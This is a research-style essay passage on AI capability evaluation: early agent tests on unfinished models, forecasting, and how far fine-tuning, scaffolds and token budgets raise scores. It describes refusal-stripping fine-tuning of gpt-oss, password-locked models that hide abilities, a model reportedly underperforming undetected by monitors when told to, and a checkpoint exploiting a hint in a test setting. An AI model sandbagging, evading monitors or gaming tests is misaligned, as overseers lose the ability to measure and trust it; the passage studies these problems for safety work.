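If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model's pass@256 is roughly a ceiling on its single-attempt score after reinforcement learning. It would still be a poor forecast of that score, because models trained with six different algorithms scored about 43 points below it on a single attempt. A developer who used it as a forecast would run many unnecessary full assessments, but reinforcement learning alone would rarely cause them to miss a model that needed one.

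If their critics are right, the ceiling can fail for the hardest problems, which are often the ones that matter for a capability threshold. Pass@k could still be useful for ranking models, as it was for Kang and colleagues, but a score near zero would not justify skipping the full assessment. Whether or not the critics are right, a high pass@k is a good reason to run the full assessment, even if the single-attempt score is low.

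The ceiling also has limited scope, even by Yue and colleagues' account. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised scores well above the base model's at every number of attempts tested. Many developers use such solutions in supervised fine-tuning. Mid-training can raise the ceiling too, so a measurement from the middle of pretraining doesn't carry over to the finished base model. Finally, the ceiling applies to the trained model's single attempts. If an attacker can make many attempts, the relevant comparison is between the base model's pass@k and the trained model's pass@k, and *EvoLM*'s 4-billion-parameter model gained nearly 11 points in pass@16.

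On four-option questions, guessing alone gives a pass@16 of 99%, so pass@k is informative only where a lucky guess is unlikely. Even then, no successes in 256 independent attempts shows only that the true success rate is probably below about 1.2% (the 95% confidence limit), and reinforcement learning might be able to build on a rate that low. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts per problem, which is too many for a quick in-training check.

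An agent's measured capability depends on how many steps it may take in its environment, as well as how many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* defines the boundary separately for each number of steps. A base model that answers in a single step, without tools, could fail every attempt at a task because the task needs twenty steps. Its pass@k would then not be an upper bound on what an agent built from it could do.

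## Short agent tests on unfinished models

The case for waiting also depends on the developer being able to predict how much agent tools will add to a model's capabilities (premise 4). The most direct test is to give an unfinished model the tools and watch it work, but standard agent software is hard to use with a base model.

A scaffold usually starts with instructions describing the tools, marks up each message as part of a chat, and expects every reply to contain a command in an exact format. A base model has learned to continue documents, so it might continue the instructions with more instructions, leave out half of the command, or make up the command's output. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* describes two other common failures in base models, submitting work before changing anything and repeating the same command over and over. When a model fails in these ways,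 a score of zero is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

Fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing avoids this problem, but it requires a training run every time and changes the model being tested. Several teams have instead looked for tests that work on a base model without fine-tuning.

### Substitutes for running an agent

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) turned successful agent runs into questions. For software, they took runs in which an agent had fixed a bug, showed the model everything up to some step, and asked it to write the next command or choose the next plan. The wrong options for the plan came from later steps of the same run. They also collected set-up instructions from 489 code repositories and made wrong answers by reordering the steps, removing one or adding a harmful one. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to answer.

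The APTBench questions were written because ordinary benchmarks had been a poor guide to finished models' performance. Six models had nearly equal scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, but their finished versions differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Base models' scores on APTBench correlated much more strongly with the finished versions' scores. However, the two comparisons cover different models because some developers had not published their base models, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

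APTBench can also give a capable model a low score. On the 241 bug-fixing questions that required writing the next command, GLM-4.5 got none right, while a smaller model from the same family got 27% right. Yet the finished GLM-4.5 was among the best models on SWE-bench Verified. Those prompts are very long, and Qin and colleagues found that dropping the longest questions strengthened the correlation. A score of exactly zero also suggests a formatting problem. On another set of questions, which involved picking the faulty piece of code from four, all 14 base models scored between 22% and 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

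A second approach predicts agent scores from a small, selected set of ordinary benchmark questions. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models with known agent scores, starting from a pool of tens of thousands of questions from 19 benchmarks. For each model, they used the other 13 to choose 100 questions and fit a weight to each, then predicted the model's agent score from its answers. Across four agent benchmarks, the predictions were off by 3.8 points on average and had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores. An equally accurate prediction from a sample of the agent tasks themselves cost about 100 times as much.

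On SWE-bench Verified the average error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was the lowest of the four, at 0.67. This probably means that the 14 models had similar scores, which makes a small error easy to get. The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because SWE-bench Verified involves no images, yet 65 of the 100 questions that predicted it best test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already answer the coding questions, so visual puzzles separated them better. This is the kind of statistical association that Barnett and Thiergart consider too weak for a safety argument, since a model can repair code without being able to solve visual puzzles.

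Song and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor checkpoints, but all 14 models in their experiment were finished. They warn that errors may grow for a model unlike those used to fit the weights, and a base model halfway through training is very unlike GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6.

The third substitute is likelihood, or how well a model predicts code or a recorded agent run. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a small test. The team gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra training on code, fine-tuned each version briefly, and then trained all three with identical reinforcement learning. The version with the lowest loss after fine-tuning earned the highest reward. This is encouraging, but three versions of one model are too few to estimate how large the prediction errors would be.

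When Cursor chose a base model for Composer 2, it measured how well three candidates predicted its private code. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted the code best, with a total loss about 15% lower than Kimi K2.5's. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5, which had more knowledge of coding libraries and ran efficiently on its systems. It ignored agent benchmarks at this stage because it had found them less predictive of final performance, since reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's agent skills. If Cursor is right, premise 4 is doubtful however good the early test is.

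*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* reports that DeepSeek (2026) has also explored measuring the likelihood a model assigns to recorded agent runs. All such measures score a model on situations that another agent got into. In its own run, the model might make a mistake at the third step and spend the remaining steps in situations that aren't in the recording. The measures don't test whether it would notice the mistake and recover, which is a large part of being a good agent.

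### An agent run as a document to continue

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, by some of the APTBench team, describes a method called ASAP for running the real tasks on a base model without changing its weights. ASAP presents the whole run as a document for the model to continue.

1. The software writes the task and the run so far as plain text. Headings mark the model's reasoning, and tags mark the start and end of each command and each output.
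2. It adds the first three steps of a run by a finished model, such as Kimi K2.5, so the base model can see the pattern. Every model under test gets the same three steps for a given task.
3. The base model continues the text with some reasoning and one command, and generation stops at the end of the command.
4. The software runs the command, adds the output to the document, and asks for the next step, up to a limit of 30.
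5. If the model submits its work without having edited a file, the software rejects the submission and adds a short hint. It also gives one hint if the model repeats a command. If the same failure happens again, the run ends.

The opening steps might list the files in a repository or open one that looks relevant, but the software never makes an edit for the model. The researchers checked that these steps didn't give away the solution, and limited them to three because longer openings began to include parts of the fix.

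ASAP takes much longer than a check on token probabilities. Eight attempts at each of the 500 bugs come to 4,000 runs per checkpoint, with up to 120,000 steps in total. A developer could make one attempt per bug instead, but then a score of 30% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

### Nine checkpoints of one model

The researchers used ASAP to follow one of their own models through pretraining. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Training had five stages, and the researchers tested nine checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified.

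| End of stage | What the stage involved | Longest text in training | Bugs fixed, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falling learning rate, questions and instructions | 8,000 tokens | 10.15% |
| 3 | First recorded agent runs | 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| 4 | More agent runs | 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | More agent runs | 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

The score nearly tripled in stage 3, with most of the gain coming in the first two thirds of the stage, by the end of which the model had reached 22.95%. It is unclear how much the agent runs contributed, because stage 3 also introduced longer texts. The stage 2 model had trained only on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers had to artificially extend its context window to run the test, so its 10% score may partly reflect trouble with long inputs.

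According to records of the runs, the software could read 99% of the model's turns by the end of stage 2, and 97% of the model's tool calls were valid, so the model had mostly learned the format. But only 36% of its runs produced a change that could be applied to the code. By the end of stage 3, 64% did, and the model tested its work much more often. A developer who measured only valid tool calls at the end of stage 2 would have seen almost no room for improvement before the largest gain.

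An average of ordinary benchmarks would not have given much warning either. The researchers compared the two kinds of test over the last third of each stage:

| Stage | Change in bugs fixed | Change in ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.23 points | +0.25 points |
| 2 | +0.73 points | +2.31 points |
| 3 | +4.35 points | +0.09 points |
| 4 | +1.10 points | −0.13 points |

In stage 2, which the developers designed to improve knowledge and reasoning, the ordinary benchmarks rose more. In the other stages, those benchmarks barely moved while the agent score kept rising. Even with 4,000 runs per checkpoint, the agent gains in stages 2 and 4 could be due to chance, but the gain in stage 3 is too large for that.

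The jump in stage 3 shows that a developer deciding whether to wait can't assume a low score in one stage will hold in the next. The jump was somewhat predictable, though, because it came with a planned change in the training data, which the developer would have known about.

### From the early score to the finished model

The ASAP team also tested whether early agent scores carry over to later ones. They gave four base models the same light fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. Separately, they compared two base models with the versions their developers released after full post-training. All scores are for one attempt at each bug in SWE-bench Verified.

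| Model | Base model with ASAP | After light fine-tuning | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.12% | 18.70% | |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.38% | 19.60% | |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 49.40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | | 74.00% |

The four models kept their order after light fine-tuning, so the rank correlation is 1, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the gains ranged from 2.75 points for Qwen3.5 9B to 12.22 for Qwen3 30B, and the two weakest models gained most. A developer who measured gains of about three points on the two stronger models, and allowed for five to be safe, would have underestimated the gains of the two weaker models by about seven points.

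The surprise was much larger after full post-training, with the gap between the two models growing from 3.5 points for the base versions to 24.6 points for the released versions. A developer who had seen only the Qwen3.5 35B results could have used them to forecast MiMo-V2.5's score. Adding Qwen's 15.17-point gain to MiMo's base score gives 52.87%, and applying Qwen's proportional gain gives 54.4%. Both forecasts are about 20 points too low. If the capability threshold had been 60%, the developer would have skipped the full assessment of a model that was well above it.

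The comparison is rough because both the test and the model changed. The base models got three opening steps and occasional hints, while the released versions ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold without that help. The researchers call the comparison descriptive and treat the four-model result only as a consistency check. They do not claim that ASAP fully predicts scores after post-training.

Giving the base models eight attempts at each bug did not show the upper limit of their ability either. The base version of MiMo-V2.5 fixed 59.4% of the bugs at least once in eight attempts, but the released version fixed 74.0% in one. The base version of Qwen3.5 35B did better in eight attempts (56.2%) than the released version did in one (49.4%). Cursor also found that reinforcement learning on agent tasks raised both the average result and the best of several attempts, so Yue and colleagues' finding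 on math and programming problems may not extend to agents.

The transcripts showed a difference between the base models that the scores didn't. MiMo-V2.5's base model often explored the code until it ran out of steps, and 35% of its runs ended without any change, compared with 23% for Qwen3.5 35B. Among the runs that did produce a change, MiMo-V2.5 succeeded 58% of the time and Qwen3.5 35B 44%. Post-training is good at teaching a model to finish and submit its work, and only 1.6% of the released MiMo-V2.5's runs ended without a change. An evaluator who had read the transcripts might therefore have expected MiMo-V2.5 to pull ahead, though probably not by so much. This explanation is based on two models whose results were already known, and nobody has tested it as a forecast.

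### Format and scaffold

An early agent score also depends heavily on the format the evaluators use to write out the run. The researchers tried four formats on 100 randomly chosen bugs, with three attempts at each. One was JSON, a strict data format in which a single misplaced bracket can make a command unreadable.

| Format of the run | Qwen3.5 35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
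| Headings only (Markdown) | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| Tags only (XML) | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Headings and tags | 33.00% | 42.00% |
| Headings and tags, no opening steps | 24.00% | 28.00% |

A developer using JSON would have scored a base model at 4%, while its released version scores 49%. Giving the models the opening steps from another model's run raised one model's score by 9 points and the other's by 14. Which model wrote those steps mattered much less, changing the scores by at most 3 points.

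Scores also depend on the scaffold. The researchers ran six base models in both SWE-agent and OpenHands, another widely used scaffold, with the same adaptations. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.89, so the models mostly kept their order. But Qwen3.5 9B rose from 21.85% in SWE-agent to 32.95% in OpenHands, while Qwen3 30B fell from 7.38% to 4.00%. The 11-point gain for Qwen3.5 9B was about four times its gain from the light fine-tuning. Finished models are sensitive to their set-up too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026.

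It makes sense to run each checkpoint in at least two scaffolds and use the higher score. SWE-bench Verified is public, and Cursor reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. Some of what ASAP measures could also be memory. The ASAP experiments cover software repair, command-line tasks and web research, and none of them compares an early score with the result of a fully elicited test of a dangerous capability.

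### Forecasts for light and heavy elicitation

Developers could also forecast agent scores from past progress, with separate forecasts for light and heavy elicitation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) did this for the best models available at each date. Enough time has passed to check some of its forecasts.

They first fit a straight line to forecast a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating measures how often people prefer the model's answers to those of other models. They then convert the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, much as Magnusson and colleagues converted loss into accuracy.

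In tests on past data from ordinary benchmarks, this method had a root mean squared error of about 9.5 percentage points for leading models.

The light forecast used results from 17 models run in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. The heavy forecast added the best published results, many from scaffolds built for the benchmark. When the forecasts were made, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The forecasts put the leading score by January 2026 at 54% with light elicitation and 87% with heavy elicitation.

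Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives results for the end of 2025, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives later results from a simple scaffold.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, heavy elicitation, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% at the end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks), light elicitation, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 at the end of 2025 |
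| SWE-bench Verified reaching 90%, light elicitation | January 2028 | 97.0% by September 2026 |

The heavy forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high, within the method's usual error. Human forecasters also overestimated the score, with a median forecast of 88% in the AI 2025 forecasting survey, whose results Epoch AI analyzed. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach a score of 1, which matches human experts, around December 2026, about a year later than the models did. Their 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, included the actual date but was too wide to be much help in scheduling a test. The RE-Bench result may also reflect more elicitation than the forecast assumed.

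The forecast for light elicitation on SWE-bench Verified was the least accurate of the three. The 97% came from Claude Opus 5 running in mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple loop with command-line access and no special tools. This scaffold is at least as basic as the one Pimpale and colleagues used, yet the score passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast. Memorized fixes may have raised the score. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress could be faster than they forecast because their data came mostly from models that predated long reasoning.

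They had expected heavy elicitation to add 33 points in January 2026. By September, it could add at most 3 points to the simple loop's result. Developers had probably trained into the models much of the skill that scaffolds used to supply. The gain from tools can change a great deal from one generation of models to the next, so a developer who relies on premise 4 can't measure it once and reuse the figure.

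Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for Cybench, a set of professional hacking competition tasks, were closer together, at 55% with light elicitation and 66% with heavy elicitation in January 2026. They think the gap is narrow mostly because few people had yet tried to get the best possible score on Cybench, so it may not mean that better scaffolds add little to hacking ability. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than forecasters as a group had expected.

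## How much intensive elicitation adds to a first measurement

Premise 5 is that intensive effort can raise a model's score by only a bounded amount, and that the model isn't underperforming on the check. Researchers can test the first part on a finished model by measuring it in an ordinary set-up, then seeing how much they can raise the score with better tools, more attempts or their own fine-tuning. The developer's training is over, so any gain comes from the researchers' work.

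### Agents built on GPT-4

METR published an experiment of this kind in March 2024. It built agents on several versions of GPT-4 and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming problems, server repairs, rough numerical estimates and questions that required web research. The simplest agent had a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for Python code. METR then added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.

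| Agent | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simplest agent | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, simplest agent | 30% ± 6 |
| The same release, most elaborate agent | 38% ± 6 |

METR estimated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent made about as much difference. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model already competently trained as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

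That conclusion is encouraging for premise 5, but the premise requires an upper limit on the gain, and a statistically insignificant gain isn't necessarily small. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could have been as large as 16 points.

The figures could also be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so it may have overstated what post-training added. It also favored tasks on which its agents were likely to differ, which would inflate every gap. The figures could be too low because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and because its tasks were not especially dangerous. OpenAI's training may have covered dangerous tasks less well, leaving an attacker more to gain.

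More scaffolding doesn't always help, either. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. An evaluator who had tried only those two could have wrongly blamed the model for the poor results.

### Gains measured in training compute

Percentage points are hard to compare between tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new tool or technique. If scores rise by g points with each doubling of compute, and a tool adds s points, then

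compute-equivalent gain = 2^(s ÷ g)

If a tool adds 14 points on a test where each doubling of compute adds 6, it raises the score as much as using about five times the compute. If each doubling added 12 points, the same gain would be equivalent to using only 2.2 times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results and ran no new experiments. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

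Expressing elicitation gains as equivalent increases in training compute is convenient for in-training checks because a developer knows how much compute separates one checkpoint from the next. If tools could improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the developer should ask whether a model trained with five times the compute would still be below the threshold. But the equivalent increase depends on the task, so a figure from math questions is weak evidence about hacking.

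### Larger token budgets

More recently, evaluators have measured the effect of letting agents work longer. AISI found that models' success rates on its short cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed per task. About 8% of the tasks took a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

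A quick check usually has a small budget, so it will miss successes of this kind. The shortfall also changes between model generations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI tested models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models gained disproportionately from larger budgets. The margin a developer measured on last year's model could therefore be too small for this year's. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

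When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, the model's performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected more tokens to improve it further. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it caps tokens at 2.5 million so that it can compare models fairly. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate these estimates. The capped figures are useful for tracking trends, but they are a poor measure of the most a model can do.

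### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Measuring the elicitation gap before release was especially important for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025 with public weights. Anyone can fine-tune the model, and OpenAI can't withdraw it if someone finds a way to make it dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first tried to fine-tune the model to be dangerous, as an attacker might.

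They assumed a skilled attacker with good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward a near-final checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert-written material, and another on hacking competitions, with a command line and a browser.

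#### Biology

The fine-tuned model scored substantially higher than the released model on many of the biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. This was clearest on a set of long written questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model scored above OpenAI's approximate expert baseline of 20%.

On other tests, the extra training was not enough. OpenAI found early on that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so it built training data for that skill. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the 54% expert baseline. Having several copies of the model answer a question and vote made no difference on the one multiple-choice test for which OpenAI reported the result.

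#### Cybersecurity

The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level competition problems, but the gain was within the margin of error. Without hints, none of the models succeeded in any of five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions, and a scaffold in which the model chose among several next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

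They suggest several reasons for the difference from biology. Gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser rarely helped either, because the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on agent skills, so a little more training on hacking couldn't fix them. This agrees with METR's finding that most of the gain comes from competent post-training.

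Repeated attempts could still raise the solve rate. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional problems with 367 attempts at each. They point out that a well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching open-source code for flaws, but that so many attempts on a live system would risk attracting attention.

#### How firm the upper limit is

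According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's High threshold in either field. Testing the fine-tuned model is a much better basis for the decision than testing the released version, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had got better results with agents that delegate work to other agents. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and an attacker could try adding it back.

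METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. The review was narrow because OpenAI ruled out suggestions it couldn't carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI also had the right to approve what METR published. METR was satisfied with how OpenAI handled five of its six most urgent recommendations. The exception was a request for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below certain expert baselines, but without the thresholds they can't tell how close it came to a High rating.

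### Refusals in a newer model

Removing refusals doesn't always raise scores as much as it did for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Astra's results on several biology tests, including some from a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with requests the released model would refuse.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Release version | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
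| Effects of mutations on a protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Entry of bat viruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The differences are small, and on the protein test the helpful-only version did slightly worse. Astra may have had little reason to refuse these tests, which ask for numerical predictions from laboratory data.

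On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, though, OpenAI's adjustment for refusals raised Astra's score from 48.44% to 63.46%. Both figures are well above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4% for that test, so the adjustment didn't change the result, but it would have if the threshold had been 55%.

### Tests with a known answer

In all these studies, evaluators who stop finding improvements can't tell whether the model has reached its limit or they just haven't found a better way to elicit its abilities. Researchers have got around this by hiding an ability in a model, so that they know in advance how much there is to find.

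Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good solutions when it saw the password and otherwise to imitate the poor solutions of a 1-billion-parameter model. They did much the same for math problems, multiple-choice questions and finding errors in code. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

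The score with the password shows what the model can really do, so the success of any method can be expressed as a proportion:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 10% when locked and 50% with the password. If better prompts raise the locked score to 14%, they recover a tenth of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning that raises it to 46% recovers nine tenths.

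#### What fine-tuning recovered

On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords.

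The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's solutions as examples, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but below its own true level. On finding errors in code, even good examples left the locked model well below its true level, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. If evaluators have no good examples but can recognize a good answer, reinforcement learning can often recover most of the ability, as long as the model's first attempts are not too poor.

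#### What prompting and steering recovered

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, including prompting and steering. In steering, the evaluator adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity as it answers. The researchers used ordinary password-locked models and a new kind they designed to be harder to unlock. They made the new kind using circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing.

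On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken model. Combining methods tended to help, but the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

#### Consequences for a prompt-only check

An in-training check that relies on prompts alone could therefore miss an ability completely. The risk seems greatest on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, where a few good examples also recovered the most ability. At little cost, a developer could fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint on a handful of expert solutions, rerun the check, and keep the higher of the two scores in case fine-tuning made the model worse.

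These experiments can't measure how often real models have hidden abilities, because the researchers gave the models the ability and then hid it by further training. An ability that a model has never used might be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't measure what a model could gain from tools, scaffolds or a very large fine-tuning run. If a model's ability exceeds the evaluators' own, they may have no good examples to train it on.

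The second half of premise 5, that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, is harder to support. OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without being detected by the monitors. A clean report from those monitors is therefore limited reassurance. The result isn't evidence that Astra underperformed in its real assessments, because OpenAI had to ask for this behavior.

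### Developers' own records

The most useful evidence for a developer deciding whether to wait would be both an early score and a fully elicited score for each of its own earlier models. The closest published cases are less complete.

#### Anthropic's tests in 2024

Anthropic said in 2024 that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation in its tests was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team later acknowledged that there had been significant under-elicitation, but argued that the model was so far below the capability thresholds that better elicitation probably would not have taken it across them.

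This reasoning applies premise 5, and it may well have been right. A weak test can be enough when the model is far enough from the threshold, but Anthropic measured that distance with the same weak test. To be confident, it would have needed an independent estimate of how much the missing elicitation would have raised the results, for instance from repeating the tests on the same model with more effort.

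#### Astra's cybersecurity assessment

OpenAI took about four weeks to confirm that Astra met its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's first announcement, on August 7, 2026, drew on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert opinion. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on August 18. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 after more tests.

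The later tests show why a quick measurement would have been hard to interpret. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test could not measure any gain from extra effort. Some of the score may also have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

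The most important evidence came from long, open-ended attempts. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, with web access and up to 64 copies working together. They supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

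Irregular got a different result on the hardest targets. In its tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But no attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the most difficult group. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, and its targets may have been different, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to elicitation. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have doubted that Astra met the Critical definition.

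OpenAI's August announcements included no cybersecurity scores, so outsiders can't calculate how much the later work added. It is also unclear whether the August and September assessments used the same weights. The early warning was correct that the model needed a closer look, but it did not measure the elicitation gap.

OpenAI runs some of its tests on unfinished models. It reports that in one biology test, interim checkpoints inferred from the name of a setting that each group of five candidates contained exactly one right answer, which the test was meant to hide. An early score can therefore be too high as well as too low, so evaluators need to read transcripts before comparing it with a later one.

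### A fixed safety margin

The simplest way to use premise 5 is to add a fixed margin to every early score. METR's evaluation protocol recommends a margin to cover improvements the developer might make before the next round of tests, or outsiders might make if they stole the weights. The right size for the margin is hard to choose because the measured gaps vary so much.

| Model and test | First score | Later score | Gain in points |
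|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, exploiting memory flaws, better scaffold | 5% | 71% | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repairing software, best public scaffold | 33% | 62% | 29 |
| Astra, laboratory troubleshooting, adjusted for refusals | 48% | 63% | 15 |
| GPT-4, METR's agent tasks, better tools and action selection | 30% | 38% | 8 |

A margin of 20 points would have covered the last two cases but not the first two. A margin of 70 points would have covered all four, but with a threshold of 50%, a developer would have to fully assess every model, including one that scored zero. Multiplying the score doesn't work much better, because the later scores range from 1.3 to 14 times the earlier ones, and a developer who multiplied by 14 would have to fully assess any model that scored above about 3.5%. These four cases are not a random sample, and researchers may be more likely to publish large gains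 than small ones, but a safety margin still has to cover the large gains.

The gap also changes over time, and not always in the same direction. Special scaffolds now add much less on SWE-bench Verified than they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newer models gain more from large token budgets. A developer that accounts only for the smaller gain from scaffolds could therefore set its margin too low.

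Developers can also reduce part of the gap by improving the check itself. The smallest gains in this section, METR's 8 points and the 4 points or less that other methods added to gpt-oss in hacking, came after competent post-training and with working tools. Refusals weren't a problem in the gpt-oss hacking tests. If the check already uses a helpful-only version of the model, a sound scaffold and a generous token budget, later effort has less to add. But each improvement makes the check slower and more expensive, and most require a model that has had some post-training.

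Another way to set the margin is to match the effort of a likely attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers having evaluators put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker would, but judges this probably too conservative to be a good use of resources. It also warns that someone may discover a new elicitation technique after a model is released and show that the model's safeguards were inadequate. For a model with public weights, such as gpt-oss, the margin would have to cover every technique anyone invents after release.

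A developer can get a more realistic margin from its own recent models by measuring the gap separately for each kind of danger and using the largest gap it has found. The next model's gap could still be larger. If the developer has measured nine models and the next one is similar to them, the chance of this is one in ten. With 19 models, it is one in 20. The chance is higher if newer models respond better to elicitation than older ones did.

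## The cost of a missed capability and where to set the cut-off

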